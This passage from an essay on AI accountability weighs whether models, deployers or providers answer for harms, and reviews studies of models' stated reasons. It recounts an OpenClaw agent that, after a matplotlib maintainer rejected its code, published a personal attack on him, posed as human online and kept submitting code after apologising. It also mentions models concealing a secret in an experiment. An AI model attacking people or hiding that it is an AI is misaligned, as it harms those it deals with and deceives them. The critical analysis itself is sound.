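The experiment has other weaknesses. All the dilemmas come from two basic scenarios, and the opposite training texts were more than twice as long as the originals, so some of the effect may come from their style. The paper also describes keeping the secret as the safe choice in its design but treats concealment as misbehaviour in its results. A forum would have to settle which choice is wrong before it could judge any model's reasons.

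The results show that the people who choose the training data and the people who write the prompt can change the reasons a model gives, so both may bear some responsibility. But this makes the reasons less useful as an account. If one prompt can turn all of a model's reasons into appeals to principle, a deployer could use such a prompt to make its decisions sound better without improving them.

Earlier research questioned whether a model's stated reasons reflect what produced its answer. Nguyen and colleagues reply that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers, because it can't observe anybody's inner processes. This is only partly convincing, because courts also let the other side check explanations against the records, as happened with Justin Fox's testimony in the grants case. A model's reasons need a similar check, such as rerunning a refused loan application with less debt if the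 model gave debt as the reason. Until they are checked, they are weak evidence of why the model decided as it did.

A model also can't be punished in any ordinary sense. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, holds that accountability requires sanctions. In his scheme, the forum questions a party responsible for the AI, and the forum's judgement should lead to updates that make the AI behave better.

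In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Cranefield and Oren (2026) make the strongest case for treating the model as an actor. They ask what software agents would need to demand accounts from one another and give them. A delivery agent that missed a deadline could explain that a road was closed, and the agent that placed the order could send it a better plan. They expect a rational agent to put more effort into goals it must answer for, to avoid sanctions. This might work well between programs, and it would serve the learning purpose that Bovens described. But a sanction deters an agent only if somebody designed the agent to avoid it, and lowering a program's score does nothing for the patient with pneumonia. Retraining the model could protect later patients, but the provider would have to do it and pay for it, so it makes more sense to treat the provider as the actor.

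### Arrangements that leave nobody answerable

In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible until they are changed, however hard people try. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to derive 20 conditions that have this effect, and turned each into a question. One question is whether a specific person answers for harmful results, and another is whether the person formally responsible has the authority to intervene.

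They applied the questions to OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. In early 2026 an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It presented itself as human on GitHub, X and a blog, and for over a week nobody could identify the person running it. About a quarter of the online comments the maintainer saw supported the agent. The agent posted an apology and immediately continued submitting code to other projects.

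The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions, but at least three of them (the software is not a legal person, is not a natural person, and can't learn from punishment) would apply to COMPAS or any other program, so the count makes the problem look worse than it is. The missing operator was more unusual, and rules could address that, for instance by requiring every agent to carry the registration of a person who answers for it.

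*No One to Blame* ranks the conditions by how hard they are to remove. Some need only existing measures, such as naming a responsible person. Others need new rules, such as penalties larger than the profit from ignoring the old ones. The rest can't be removed, because a model can't experience punishment or remorse. In those cases, the law can make humans liable regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems. Lawmakers can therefore still hold people accountable, even though they can't hold the model accountable.

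The interviews also showed that some people who build or run AI systems don't know accountability standards exist, a problem missing from the papers the researchers reviewed. New rules for every firm in a supply chain would achieve little if the firms didn't know about them.

### Where the answers conflict

The approaches conflict most directly over the deployer. A law about uses places the main duty on the hospital, but Cobbe and colleagues point out that the hospital can't see much of what it would need to know. Lawmakers could reconcile the two by basing the standard on the use and requiring each supplier to provide the evidence that only it has. The hospital would answer for whether the summaries are safe enough for a change of shift, and the provider would answer for announcing the update.

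It is harder to settle whether guarantees for the parts add up to a guarantee for the whole. Percy and d'Avila Garcez assume that assurance can pass from one firm to the next, but Neumann and Singh give good reasons to doubt it. Even if the provider's tests and the vendor's review of its instruction were both sound, the patient would still get the water, so somebody has to test the assembled tool after every change. The vendor is best placed to do this because it has both the instruction and access to the model, though only the hospital can test how the tool works on a busy ward.

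Under either approach, a model's stated reasons can serve as evidence if someone checks them. Treating the model itself as an accountable actor is different, because it lets everyone in the supply chain blame the model. The government tried this in the grants case, and the court rejected it. Percy and d'Avila Garcez nevertheless suggest that sufficiently autonomous agents will need to be accountable for their conduct much as other users are, perhaps with some practical form of personhood. The matplotlib incident is a warning against this, because the agent had a name and a public profile and even offered an apology, while the person who could have stopped it stayed out of sight.
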